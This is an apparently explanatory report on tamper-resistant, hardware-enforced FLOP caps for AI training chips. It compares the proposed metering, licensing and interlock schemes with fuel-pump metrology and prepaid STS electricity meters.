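# Tamper-resistant FLOP caps on AI chips: lessons from seals and secure meters in other regulated devices

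## What a FLOP cap is and whom it has to hold against

A FLOP cap is a hardware-enforced limit on how much computation an AI chip, a group of connected chips or a single training run may perform. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and the computation used to train an AI model is usually measured in FLOPs. Researchers have proposed such caps as a way for governments to hold AI developers to an agreed limit.

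A FLOP cap is hard for a regulator to enforce because the chip is in somebody else's building, inside a machine that its owner can open. Electricity companies have the same problem with prepaid meters, transport authorities with tachographs (which record driving time in trucks), and nuclear inspectors with the equipment they seal and leave in a plant. These older devices rely on counters, seals, casings and inspections, and people have been trying to cheat them for decades.

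### Why regulators count operations

Developers train AI models on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI. Most are data-centre graphics processors (GPUs); Google's TPUs are another kind. FLOP is a number of operations, while FLOPS is a speed, in operations per second. A training run on N chips that each sustain r operations per second for t seconds uses C = N × r × t FLOP. A single accelerator that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would take almost 800 years to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand of them would take 29 days.

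Regulators care about computation because it tracks what a model can do. More computation and data have made models more capable in a fairly regular way, and the computation used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade, according to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Computation is also easier to police than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy, because it needs physical chips from a handful of suppliers. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected.

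The EU and the United States have both set thresholds for this quantity. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered computing clusters that had fast networking and could perform at least 10^20 operations per second. The US government revoked the order in January 2025.

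Crossing one of these thresholds creates duties for a company but doesn't affect its chips. Developers also supply the figures themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had set up an independent technical way to check them.

A hardware cap would inherit other weaknesses of a fixed number. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less computation, so a threshold loses its meaning over the years. Ansari, drawing on Pistillo and Villalobos, also lists ways of gaining capability that the count misses: fine-tuning an existing model, transferring a large model's abilities to a smaller one, enlarging a model after its initial training, and using the extra computation when the model answers questions. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, accept that computation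 is an indirect proxy for danger. They still prefer it as the main trigger because a limit on computation acts before the model exists, while tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. In their scheme, capability tests would be secondary, and regulators would lower the threshold when a model matched earlier ones with less computation.

### From operating licences to the "Pause Button"

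An early detailed proposal for enforcing AI rules inside the chip is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They were concerned first with export control, and wanted every high-performance data-centre AI chip to have a security module that would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware (a device's low-level software) and, where the rules required one, a valid operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, and could stop a smuggled chip by withholding renewal. Licensing itself did not require the chip to count its operations.

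In the same year, a report from the research organisation RAND, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, described schemes closer to a FLOP cap. Ansari summarises two of them. Under "Offline Licensing", a GPU would fall to 1% of its computing performance once its licence ran out. Under "Fixed Set", a chip would exchange data at high speed only with a preauthorised group of other chips.

Al Ramiah and colleagues built on this work in September 2025 with the "Compute Pause Button", a plan to halt any training run in the world that exceeds an agreed limit on computation. The plan combines hardware controls, including "tamper-proof FLOP caps", with tracking of chips from factory to user and legal instruments such as export controls and production quotas. An international body would set the limit and certify chip designs. The hardware would count operations, halt a run before it passed the limit, and keep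 secure records for auditors. It might also disable itself if it detected an intrusion. Manufacturers could build the counter into new chips or add a secure module to existing ones.

To protect against tampering, the plan relies on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), a separate proposal by James Petrie and colleagues. A flexHEG puts the accelerator in a protective casing with a second, smaller processor, called the guarantee processor, which checks the accelerator's instructions and data transfers against agreed rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that flexHEGs are not yet available, and they describe two substitutes that could be ready sooner. They rated the three options as follows.

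| Mechanism | What it limits | Resistance to tampering | Research time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP cap on a flexHEG | Total operations | High | Several years | Splitting a run into smaller tasks |
| Offline licensing through firmware | Operations until the next licence | Low | Within a year | Forged or circumvented licences |
| Fixed sets | Connections between chips | Medium | Less than a year | Training spread over separate clusters |

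The "high" rating in the first row is for a design that nobody had yet built to that standard. A determined owner could more easily defeat the options with short timelines.

### Caps on a chip, a cluster or a training run

A FLOP cap can apply to each chip, a cluster or a whole training run, and the choice determines how much of an owner's activity the cap limits.

A cap per chip is the simplest kind, because each chip needs only its own counter, but an owner can get around it by spreading a large training run over more chips. In the example above, 10,000 chips shared a run of 10^25 FLOP, so each performed 10^21. If the owner used 100,000 chips, each would perform only 10^20, well below a cap of 10^21 per chip. A much lower cap would stop that run, but it would also stop harmless work, since a chip in steady use at the speed assumed here passes 10^21 FLOP within a month whatever it computes.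 A workable cap per chip therefore needs a way to top up the allowance, and whoever grants the top-up needs to know what the other chips are doing. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider the splitting of large runs the main gap in per-chip caps, and they suggest closing it with limits on cluster size or with central licence servers.

A cap per cluster, the approach used by the fixed set, restricts how many chips can work together or how fast data can move between them. It limits how fast an owner can accumulate operations, but not the total. A run that takes 10,000 chips 29 days would take 1,000 chips 290 days. That delay may be all a regulator wants. But the approach relies on large training runs needing fast connections, and that need is declining. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work from Google DeepMind in which training achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth between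 groups of chips. They conclude that fixed sets make sense only when combined with a mechanism that tracks total computation.

A cap per training run is closest to what the legal thresholds describe. In the version Petrie and colleagues proposed, each secure processor attaches a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it, and passes both to the next processor. Adding up the receipts, starting from the random numbers with which training began, gives the total computation behind the finished model. Because the count travels with the results, the total does not fall when a run is spread over more machines or when training resumes after a pause. This requires every chip in the run to carry the mechanism and be able to trust the other chips' receipts.

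*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes existing export controls as restricting the processing performance of the chips that companies may sell to certain regions. These controls limit a chip's speed before it is sold, whereas a FLOP cap limits total computation. A buyer of slower chips can still reach any total by using more of them or running them for longer.

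### The parts of a usage limit

RAND's analysis, which O'Gara and colleagues adopt, divides a licensing scheme into a meter that measures use, a licence that specifies how much use remains, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip when none remains. These three parts would be enough if the owner never touched the hardware. Because the owner might open it, the scheme also needs physical protection for those parts and inspections.

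A prepaid electricity meter has all five parts. It counts the kilowatt-hours a household uses and subtracts them from a credit, which the customer typically tops up by entering a purchased code. When the credit reaches zero, a switch inside the meter cuts the supply. A sealed case covers the counter and the switch, and the electricity company sends staff to inspect the seals. The parts depend on one another, because an accurate counter is useless if the switch no longer opens, and an unchecked seal deters only people who don't know that nobody checks it.

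In an AI chip, the counter would register operations or a proxy for them, such as clock cycles, and the code would be a digitally signed message. The bigger difference is how much someone could gain by cheating. A household that cheats its meter saves the price of its electricity. O'Gara and colleagues expect that a developer or government that secretly escaped a limit on AI training could gain a large economic or military advantage, and would spend accordingly to do so.

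### Four degrees of protection

Writers on the subject use several similar words for the physical protection. O'Gara and colleagues define them in this way:

- Tamper-evident measures do not prevent tampering, but an inspector can notice quickly and cheaply that it has happened.
- Tamper-resistant measures raise the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers, though not of all.
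- Tamper-responsive measures (O'Gara and colleagues write "tamper-respondent") react to tampering that the device has detected, for example by deleting cryptographic keys when someone opens the casing.
- Tamper-proof measures make tampering impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker.

Two of these definitions depend on the attacker's budget. The same casing may be tamper-proof where the only plausible attacker is a small company, but only tamper-resistant where an intelligence service might attack it. Calling a FLOP cap "tamper-proof", as the proposals do, is therefore a claim about future attackers as much as about the device, and no known device has been shown to withstand all of them. Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim for the lower standard of tamper-evidence, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors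 verify that states keep their declared nuclear material in peaceful use. However, evidence of tampering is useful only if inspectors can get to the chip and the owner has something to lose when they find it.

### Three kinds of attacker

Chip security has mostly been used to protect users from outsiders who want to steal their data or take over their machines. With a FLOP cap, the likely attacker is the user, who has the device at hand and time to study it. CNAS notes that the commercial security features on today's chips were not typically designed for a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It also stresses that an "adversary" can be a company trying to get around a regulation, not only a hostile state.

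Aarne, Fist and Withers sort situations by how much an attacker will spend and how much the attacker fears discovery. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very afraid of being caught. For example, a cloud company in a country with working courts might use up its allowance a few days before finishing a customer's job. It might try changing a setting or reusing an old licence, but it is unlikely to send its chips to a laboratory for alteration, because the savings are small and it could lose its right to operate if caught. Ordinary firmware protection and an occasional audit may be enough here.

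In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers will spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. An example would be a government that has signed a treaty limiting AI training and runs a secret programme alongside its declared one. It can hire specialists and sacrifice chips for practice, but the chips in its declared data centres must look and behave normally when inspectors arrive. Good seals are valuable here because a government that succeeds in tampering with a chip still risks being caught breaking the treaty. CNAS considers that tamper-evidence may be enough wherever occasional physical inspections are possible, and recommends it as the next step after firmware licences.

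In an openly adversarial setting, attackers spend very large sums and do not care who finds out. Such an attacker could be a government that has left the treaty and expelled the inspectors, or a military laboratory working with smuggled chips. The outside world would learn nothing new from a broken seal. The cap holds only if defeating it costs more than the attacker can pay, or if the attempt destroys the chip. A government can suddenly switch from covert to open attacks and keep the chips it already has, so a cap meant to outlast a treaty would have to withstand open attacks from the day the chip is sold.

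Ansari's analysis divides attackers into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. But a state that values its reputation may be easier to restrain with seals than a small smuggling ring with no reputation to lose, even though the state could afford far better equipment.

### What exists in late 2026

As far as public documents show, no AI accelerator on sale in early December 2026 enforces a FLOP cap. In April 2026 Ansari rated twenty governance mechanisms by readiness and labeled both on-chip metering and hardware off-switches "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

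Some of the components a FLOP cap would need are already in commercial chips. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, has counters that track floating-point operations, and it starts up only with firmware that carries a valid signature. Ansari regards the counters as the weakest basis for a cap against a hostile owner, because they are accessible through firmware and exist for debugging. Intel sells licences, under the name Intel On Demand, that unlock extra functions on its Xeon server processors, which shows that a paid-for code can control what a chip does. But Xeons are general-purpose processors, and the licences unlock features without limiting the number of operations.

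There are also designs and demonstrations. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across a future chip, each checking separately for a current authorisation, so that defeating one would not be enough. According to Ansari, each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, which makes chip area a minor objection. According to the blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, the flexHEG project showed an early prototype in November 2024, but the design was not ready for deployment and no flexHEG projects were active when the post was written. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a proof of concept that uses protected areas of Intel processors to verify and control how much customers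 use a finished AI model. This is a working usage limit of a sort, but it does not limit training.

Work on the throttling action has advanced furthest on paper. Ma and Forzani simulated an NVIDIA A100 GPU and cut back parts of its memory system while it ran typical language-model calculations. Reducing one resource to an eighth lowered performance by up to 80%, the chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, and the added circuitry was negligible. This suggests that chipmakers could cheaply build in a way to slow a chip by a chosen amount. Ma and Forzani assume that nobody can alter the hardware on the chip, so their result doesn't show whether an owner could undo the slowdown.

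The checks that operators do run on large numbers of chips concern identity and location. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The tool is software and was largely optional until the announcement, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. NVIDIA's announcement does not mention any limit on computation.

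Lawmakers and treaty researchers have looked at other ways to stop AI systems. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reported on a US bill under which the Department of Homeland Security could order the throttling or shutdown of models that cost $100 million or more to train, backed by fines of up to $20 million a day. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, covers on-chip mechanisms alongside cameras and measurements of power and network traffic in monitored data centres. The last resort it describes is shutting down the whole facility, where the operator can cut power to every chip from a single point. Such measures become harder to apply as the facility needed for a given capability shrinks.

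Capped chips would take years to have an effect even if work began now. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of involved effort, and Ansari cites a further four years for such chips to become sufficiently widespread. In the meantime, every accelerator sold without a cap adds to a stock of chips that O'Gara and colleagues expect to be harder to govern. They therefore particularly value protections that owners or manufacturers could retrofit to chips already in use.

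## Counting the operations that the cap limits

A FLOP cap depends first on the meter that counts the operations. Governments have long regulated meters because buyers have to trust readings from devices that the seller owns. These rules, known as legal metrology, cover shop scales, taximeters, electricity meters and fuel dispensers. Much of the method would apply to a chip, but FLOPs are harder to measure consistently than litres of petrol. A FLOP can stand for different amounts of work on different chips, and a large training run spreads its FLOPs over tens of thousands of chips.

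### How the law makes a meter trustworthy

The International Organisation of Legal Metrology (OIML), an intergovernmental body, writes model regulations for its member states. Its *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (2023) gives guidance on meters that contain software. In the European Union, the Measuring Instruments Directive (2014/32/EU) is binding law. The *Software Guide* (2023) from WELMEC, a cooperation of European metrology authorities, explains how to meet the directive's software requirements. The guide is advisory, but manufacturers that follow it can assume that they comply. American inspectors use *Handbook 44* (2026), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published in 1949 and now typically updates every year.

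Before a meter goes on sale, its design undergoes type evaluation, in which an authority examines one or more specimens and issues a report or certificate. Each individual meter then undergoes verification, in which an inspector checks that it meets the requirements and marks it or issues a certificate. Inspectors repeat the check while the meter is in use. They apply the maximum permissible error, which is the largest deviation from a known reference value that the rules allow. Anyone with a trustworthy reference can check whether a meter is within that limit.

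Most modern meters are also small computers, so a software change could alter the reading without touching the mechanism. OIML therefore distinguishes "legally relevant" software, which affects the measurement, from the device's other software. The two communicate through a protective interface that accepts documented commands and discards the rest. The legally relevant software has priority on the processor and must contain no hidden functions. In one of OIML's example designs, the instrument calculates a checksum of its own program and settings each time it starts, and stops if the result differs from the stored value. A manufacturer that does not separate the software has to submit all of it to legal control. This would be very burdensome for an AI chip, whose drivers and firmware change often, so a small separate metering program would be much easier to certify.

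Meters can also carry electronic seals. The simplest is a non-resettable event counter that goes up by one whenever someone changes a protected setting. A permanent mark on the meter shows the counter's original value. If the display shows a different number, OIML treats the meter as unverified, "equivalent to a broken seal". An audit trail also records the time of each change, the setting, and its old and new values. When the trail is full, the meter must either overwrite the oldest entry or refuse further changes until someone breaks the seal. Like the physical seals discussed later, these records are tamper-evident, so they help only if somebody reads them.

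OIML advises regulators to match the strictness of their rules to the risk of fraud. The factors include the value of the goods, how motivated someone would be to cheat, and whether anyone can repeat the measurement or check it afterwards. A FLOP cap would be high-risk on all of these. For example, a developer will not repeat a three-month training run for an inspector. At the higher risk level, OIML gives examples that use cryptographic hashes and signatures instead of simple checksums.

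### The same rules in a fuel dispenser

*Liquid-Measuring Devices* (2025), a section of the NIST handbook, sets out how inspectors test petrol pumps. If an inspector draws 20 litres from an ordinary pump into a measuring can, the display may be wrong by at most 100 millilitres, or 0.5%. The limit for a newly installed pump is half that. Both limits apply whether the reading is too high or too low, and the results of repeated tests may differ by at most 40% of the limit. When a station adjusts a pump, it must bring the error as close to zero as practicable, and it may not set every pump to the edge of the limit in its own favour.

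A fuel pump keeps two counts. The display shows the current sale, and an interlock blocks the next sale until the display returns to zero. A totaliser that nobody can reset records everything the meter has delivered. The pump must keep its totals through a power cut, and customers must be able to see the details of an interrupted sale for at least 15 minutes. NIST also forbids any outlet that could divert fuel between the meter and the customer.

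The type of seal depends on how technicians change the settings. A pump that they can adjust only on site needs a physical seal or two event counters, one for calibration and one for configuration. A pump that they can adjust remotely with a password needs an event logger that numbers each change and records the setting, the time and the new value. The logger must hold ten records for every protected setting, up to 1,000. For meters that dispense liquefied petroleum gas, NIST's *Liquefied Petroleum Gas (LPG) Liquid-Measuring Systems* (2026) treats any software change that affects the measurement like a change of settings. Operators manage data-centre chips over a network, so a chip's meter would need an event logger.

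Inspectors in Monroe County, New York, test about 4,500 fuel pumps at about 220 stations every year, NIST reported in 2026. A county can afford this because the reference they check each pump against is just a can of known volume.

An inspector could test a chip in a similar way. Multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) with 10,000 rows and columns each takes about 2 × 10^12 operations by the standard method. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second finishes in five milliseconds. The inspector could run this calculation and compare the counter's reading with the known number of operations. This would show whether the counter was accurate during the test. For the rest of the year, the inspector would have to rely on the evaluation of the design and on the seals.

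### What a chip could count

Data-centre GPUs already measure much of their own activity. According to Ansari, the H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic to other chips, as well as power readings. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can control and reset such performance counters, so they cannot serve as meters. A secure meter would count the same things but reset only on permitted occasions, such as the renewal of a licence.

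Designers would first have to choose the quantity.

| Quantity | What it tracks | What it misses | Cost of measuring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the arithmetic units | Operations performed | Their purpose, and how much each contributes | Low to moderate: counters exist but need securing |
| Clock cycles | Time the chip spends running | Whether the arithmetic units were busy | Very low: a single counter |
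| Memory traffic | Data moved to and from the chip's memory | Repeated arithmetic on the same data | Low to moderate: counters exist but need securing |
| Interconnect traffic | Cooperation between chips | Work that stays within one chip | Higher: a monitor must keep up with very fast links |
| Energy | Total activity, whatever the software | The kind of work and the chip's efficiency | Low for a building, higher for each chip |

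Counting the use of the arithmetic units comes closest to what the legal thresholds describe. Clock cycles are easier to count, but they give only a crude upper limit on the number of operations, based on the most a chip can perform in each cycle. If the arithmetic units work at 40% of their capacity, a meter that assumes the full rate in every cycle records two and a half times the true number of operations. It also records operations while the chip is switched on but idle.

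Memory traffic is less closely related to computation. In training, a chip typically uses each number it fetches for many operations. When a trained model generates an answer for a single user, the chip fetches a lot of data for comparatively little arithmetic. A cap on memory traffic alone would therefore restrict everyday use more than training. But measuring memory traffic alongside a count of operations could help tell the two apart. Ansari reports a similar suggestion from RAND, which was to use the share of multiply-and-add operations among all instructions as a sign of AI work.

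Traffic between chips reveals which chips are working together, something that no counter inside a single chip can show. Monitoring this traffic is difficult because the network components in current AI servers handle up to 100 gigabytes per second.

Energy has the advantage of being difficult to falsify without physical changes, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report on the flexHEG design. Data centres already meter it for the whole building. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, a steady load of 150 kilowatts. But climate simulations and molecular modelling also draw steady power, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often power-based detection of AI training would raise a false alarm. Classifiers that combine power with network and processor data have recognised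 AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That result comes from cooperative cloud customers, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against users who disguise their work. The conversion from energy to operations also changes with every generation of chips, because newer chips perform more operations per joule.

These weaknesses differ, which is a reason to measure more than one quantity. Petrie and Aarne note that an owner would then have to falsify all the measurements consistently. For example, the arithmetic counter could determine how much computation the owner has used, and the energy reading could show whether that figure was plausible.

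Whatever it counts, the meter must keep its total when the power goes off, as a petrol pump does. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow and wears out, so a chip could not update it after every operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total about once an hour, with a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the latest total if the power fails. The chip could also round the total up each time it starts. At the speed assumed above, an hour's work is about 1.4 × 10^18 operations, or 0.05% of what the chip performs in 90 days, so rounding up by that amount would use very little of an honest owner's allowance. An owner who cut the power just before a save would gain nothing, as long as the rounding covered the most operations the chip could perform between saves.

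### Why a FLOP is a poorer unit than a litre

Fuel expands as it warms, so the amount in a litre depends on the temperature. Some American wholesale meters therefore convert their readings to the volume at 15 °C, and NIST requires a label on any meter that does this. FLOP counts have no agreed reference conditions of this kind.

One problem is that chips can represent numbers in different formats, with 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and fewer bits give less precision but more speed. The H100 can perform just under 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Under the EU AI Act's definition of a floating-point operation, an operation on 4-bit numbers counts as much as one on 64-bit numbers. The definition excludes integer operations, whereas the American order of 2023 counted both integer and floating-point operations.

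US export rules instead multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits, so the H100 scores the same in 8-bit mode as in 16-bit mode. But a model trained with half the bits is not half as capable. The Chinese company DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic for its V3 model (2024) in an 8-bit format, after finding in smaller trials that this changed the training error by less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit training. Under a cap weighted by bits, such a developer could perform nearly twice as many operations as a competitor using 16 bits. An unweighted cap would allow both the same number of operations, but it would count low-precision operations in full even where they contribute less to the model.

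Sparsity also complicates the count, because some of the numbers in a neural network are zero and multiplying by them adds nothing to the result. Recent NVIDIA chips can skip half of the multiplications when the zeros follow a set pattern, which doubles their advertised top speed. Counting the skipped operations uses up part of the cap on work that the chip never did, but leaving them out makes the total depend on how the software arranges the zeros.

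Developers also repeat calculations on purpose. To save memory, they often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass (the part of each training step where the model makes predictions) adds about a third to the number of operations without improving the finished model. A counter in the chip would include the repeated operations, but a formula based on the model's size would not.

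Any estimate of operations that isn't a direct count has to account for utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43% when training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s, or roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. An estimate based on the advertised speed would be more than double the true number.

### The European Commission's 30% margin

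In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including how to estimate training computation. They describe two methods. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run, H the top speed of each chip and U the average utilisation. The second method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

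P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) in the model, and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on. The factor of six applies to a dense transformer, a common type of language model that uses all its parameters for every token. Each parameter accounts for about two operations per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the Act's threshold.

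Developers may choose their method, as long as they judge the estimate to be accurate to within 30%. This is good enough for a reporting duty when a model is well above the threshold, but it would cause trouble for a cap. If a run would reach its limit after 90 days, an error of 30% corresponds to 27 days, so two developers whose meters erred by that much in opposite directions would have to stop 54 days apart. With the 0.5% tolerance of a petrol pump, the gap would be less than a day.

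A counter built into a chip could easily be more accurate than 0.5%, because it counts whole operations. Regulators would first have to write rules for number formats, skipped operations and repeated calculations, and test each chip design against them. Under the Act, training computation includes everything intended to improve a model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, but a counter cannot record which operations served that purpose.

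### What one chip's count leaves out

At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time needs about 32,000 chips. Each chip's meter would show the same total if the chip had spent those 90 days on weather forecasts at the same speed, so a per-chip cap cannot distinguish between the two uses.

A regulator who added up the meters would still need to know which operations contributed to which model, because an owner could admit to 10^26 operations and attribute them to a hundred separate projects. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer with its own data centre who claims to use 80% of it to run finished models and 20% for training, when the entire facility is training one model. If a cloud company hosted the chips, it might notice this from how they were connected. But a developer could also present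 the successive stages of one long run as unrelated projects.

### Counting across a whole training run

Petrie and Aarne sketch a way to do this by tracking every operation that could have influenced a piece of data. They assume that each accelerator has an "interlock", a trusted component through which all data enters and leaves. The interlock counts the operations of its own accelerator by one of the methods above. It also keeps a log with a separate entry for every source that has contributed to its data. The procedure has four steps:

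1. The operator switches the accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory and then on again, so that no uncounted results remain from earlier work.
2. The interlock creates a new session identifier for itself and sets the count for that session to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another accelerator, the interlock attaches its entire log.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sources that are new to it. For a source already in its log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

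The total for any piece of data is the sum of all the entries in the log attached to it.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each kept only a single tally, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although only 3,000 operations took place. With separate entries, B returns a log showing 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A already has the 2,000 for itself, so it adds only the 1,000 for B and gets the correct total of 3,000. Keeping the higher figure works because a session's count can only rise, so the higher figure already includes the lower one.

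Accelerators in a training run exchange results constantly, so the errors in a single tally would grow quickly. If two accelerators started with equal counts and each added the other's tally to its own whenever they swapped results, their totals would double every time. After ten swaps, each total would be about 500 times too high.

Each interlock needs only the highest counts that could have affected the data it holds, not the current count of every other accelerator. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge a possible exception for work whose results never leave the accelerator, such as failed attempts to generate examples of reasoning for training. A developer that generated many examples and kept only the best would have put more computation into its model than the log recorded.

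The interlock design also handles accelerators that begin sending a result before they have finished calculating it. Operations performed after the log has been sent could still affect the rest of the message. The interlock therefore adds a margin to its count in advance and stops the transmission if the accelerator exceeds that margin. This makes the count slightly too high, but the error doesn't build up, because the other interlocks keep only the highest figure for each source instead of adding figures together.

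The log is small. Each accelerator's entry needs 16 bytes for the identifier and 12 for the count, which is enough for numbers up to about 8 × 10^28. A log of a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes, and a log of the 32,000 chips in the earlier example would take up less than one megabyte. Petrie and Aarne consider 30 megabytes insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange, though it would add proportionally more to short, frequent messages. If necessary, some machines could combine the entries of whole groups. A full record of the calculations would be far larger, growing by a gigabyte every second in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, by their rough estimate.

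When data leaves the cluster, the interlock can issue a signed certificate that includes the detailed log. If the developer later combines two results, anyone can compare the logs and count the shared sources only once. The total still depends on accurate local counts, so this scheme needs the same rules on number formats and skipped operations as a meter on a single chip.

### Data from outside the cluster

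Training requires data from outside, so a developer could bring in the results of an earlier run as if they were ordinary data, and the log would not include the operations that produced them. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering". They propose that the interlock record the amount of all incoming data and its hash, a 32-byte fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The developer would then have to explain the data or wait before using it.

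The developer would show its training data to an auditor, who might check the origin of random samples to confirm that people had produced the data. The auditor would then certify the data's hash. This gives the regulator a direct answer about where the data came from, but the developer has to reveal data that may be a trade secret. The check would also exclude synthetic data, unless it came with its own log.

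The alternative is a delay, which would slow a determined developer but not stop it. The interlock would accept data only with proof that its hash had existed for a certain time. The proof could come from an auditor or from a public blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. In Petrie and Aarne's example, the system halts every run at 10^26 FLOP and outside data must be three months old. They calculate that a developer repeatedly restarting from a saved model would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP. However, ten stages have only nine waits between them, so the minimum is 27 months plus the time to run each stage.

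A much shorter delay might keep a developer from splitting one run among several clusters working at the same time. Petrie and Aarne suggest that even a few seconds could slow such a run considerably, and an interlock with enough memory could create the delay itself by holding back the data. The delay would hinder the clusters less if they needed to exchange results less often.

Small amounts of data could enter without an explanation or a long wait, as long as the interlock kept a running total and the total stayed small. The three-month rule would burden honest developers most when they wanted to use recent material. For example, a company that wanted to train its model on last week's conversations with users would have to show them to an auditor or wait until they were three months old.

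## Allowances granted by signed codes, from prepaid electricity to AI chips

To enforce a limit, a device needs an allowance (how much use remains) as well as a counter, and the regulator needs a way to top up the allowance without a site visit. Prepaid electricity meters do this with codes that customers type in, which works even for the many meters that have no connection to the company selling the electricity. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposed much the same arrangement for AI chips, with a digitally signed licence in place of the code.

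### From purchase to supply

Most of the prepaid meters discussed here follow the Standard Transfer Specification (STS), developed in South Africa in 1993 and later adopted as the international standard IEC 62055-41. About 70 million meters in more than 40 countries use it, according to the journalist Kirsten Kelly, and more than 500 utilities sell electricity, gas or water through them.

A customer gives a meter number and pays at a shop, at a cash machine or through a banking app. The seller's system contacts the utility's vending server, which produces a 20-digit number called a token. The customer types the token into the meter at home, and the meter decodes it and adds the purchased units to its credit. When the credit runs out, the switch opens and cuts off the power.

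The 20 digits encode 66 bits. Two give the class of token. The vending server encrypts the other 64, which consist of the type of service (4 bits), a random number (4), a token identifier (24), the amount in tenths of a kilowatt-hour (16) and a checksum (16).

Each token works in only one meter, even though it doesn't contain the meter's number. Every meter has its own secret key, which the server can calculate from the meter's number and a master key for the supply area. If a neighbour enters the same token, their meter decodes it with a different key and gets nonsense, so the checksum fails.

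The token identifier, which records the minute the server issued the token, prevents reuse. The meter stores the identifiers of the tokens it has accepted most recently, typically the last 50, and rejects any token whose identifier is on the list or older than all those on it. This lets customers enter tokens in a different order than they bought them.

The meter does all of this offline, so it works in a village without a telephone network. But it accepts any token the vending server produced and cannot check whether anybody paid for it.

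### The minutes run out

The token identifier is a count of minutes from 1 January 1993. Its 24 bits allow 2^24 = 16,777,216 values, enough to cover 11,650 days, 20 hours and 16 minutes, so the count ran out on the evening of 24 November 2024 and started again from zero.

A meter that wasn't updated would have treated every new token as an old one. Enlit World's *D-day for prepay meter TID rollover* explained that it would have stopped accepting credit and cut the supply once the existing credit ran out. Clearing the meter's list of used tokens would have fixed this, but customers could then have reused their old tokens. The utilities therefore had to give each meter a new starting date and also a new key, under which old tokens no longer decode. The new starting date is 1 January 2014, so the problem will return on 24 November 2045 for meters that still use a 24-bit count.

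Changing the key meant entering special codes into every meter in use. Eskom, South Africa's national electricity company, typically issued the codes with an ordinary purchase, and customers typed them in themselves. The campaign took Eskom more than a year. In September 2023, about a month into the campaign, Creamer Media's *Eskom reports initial success in avoiding prepaid meter catastrophe* (2023) put the number of affected meters in South Africa at roughly 11 million, with Eskom responsible for 6.6 million and 164 municipalities for the rest. By the end, Eskom had recoded 7.2 million meters, according to its *Integrated report 2025* (2025).

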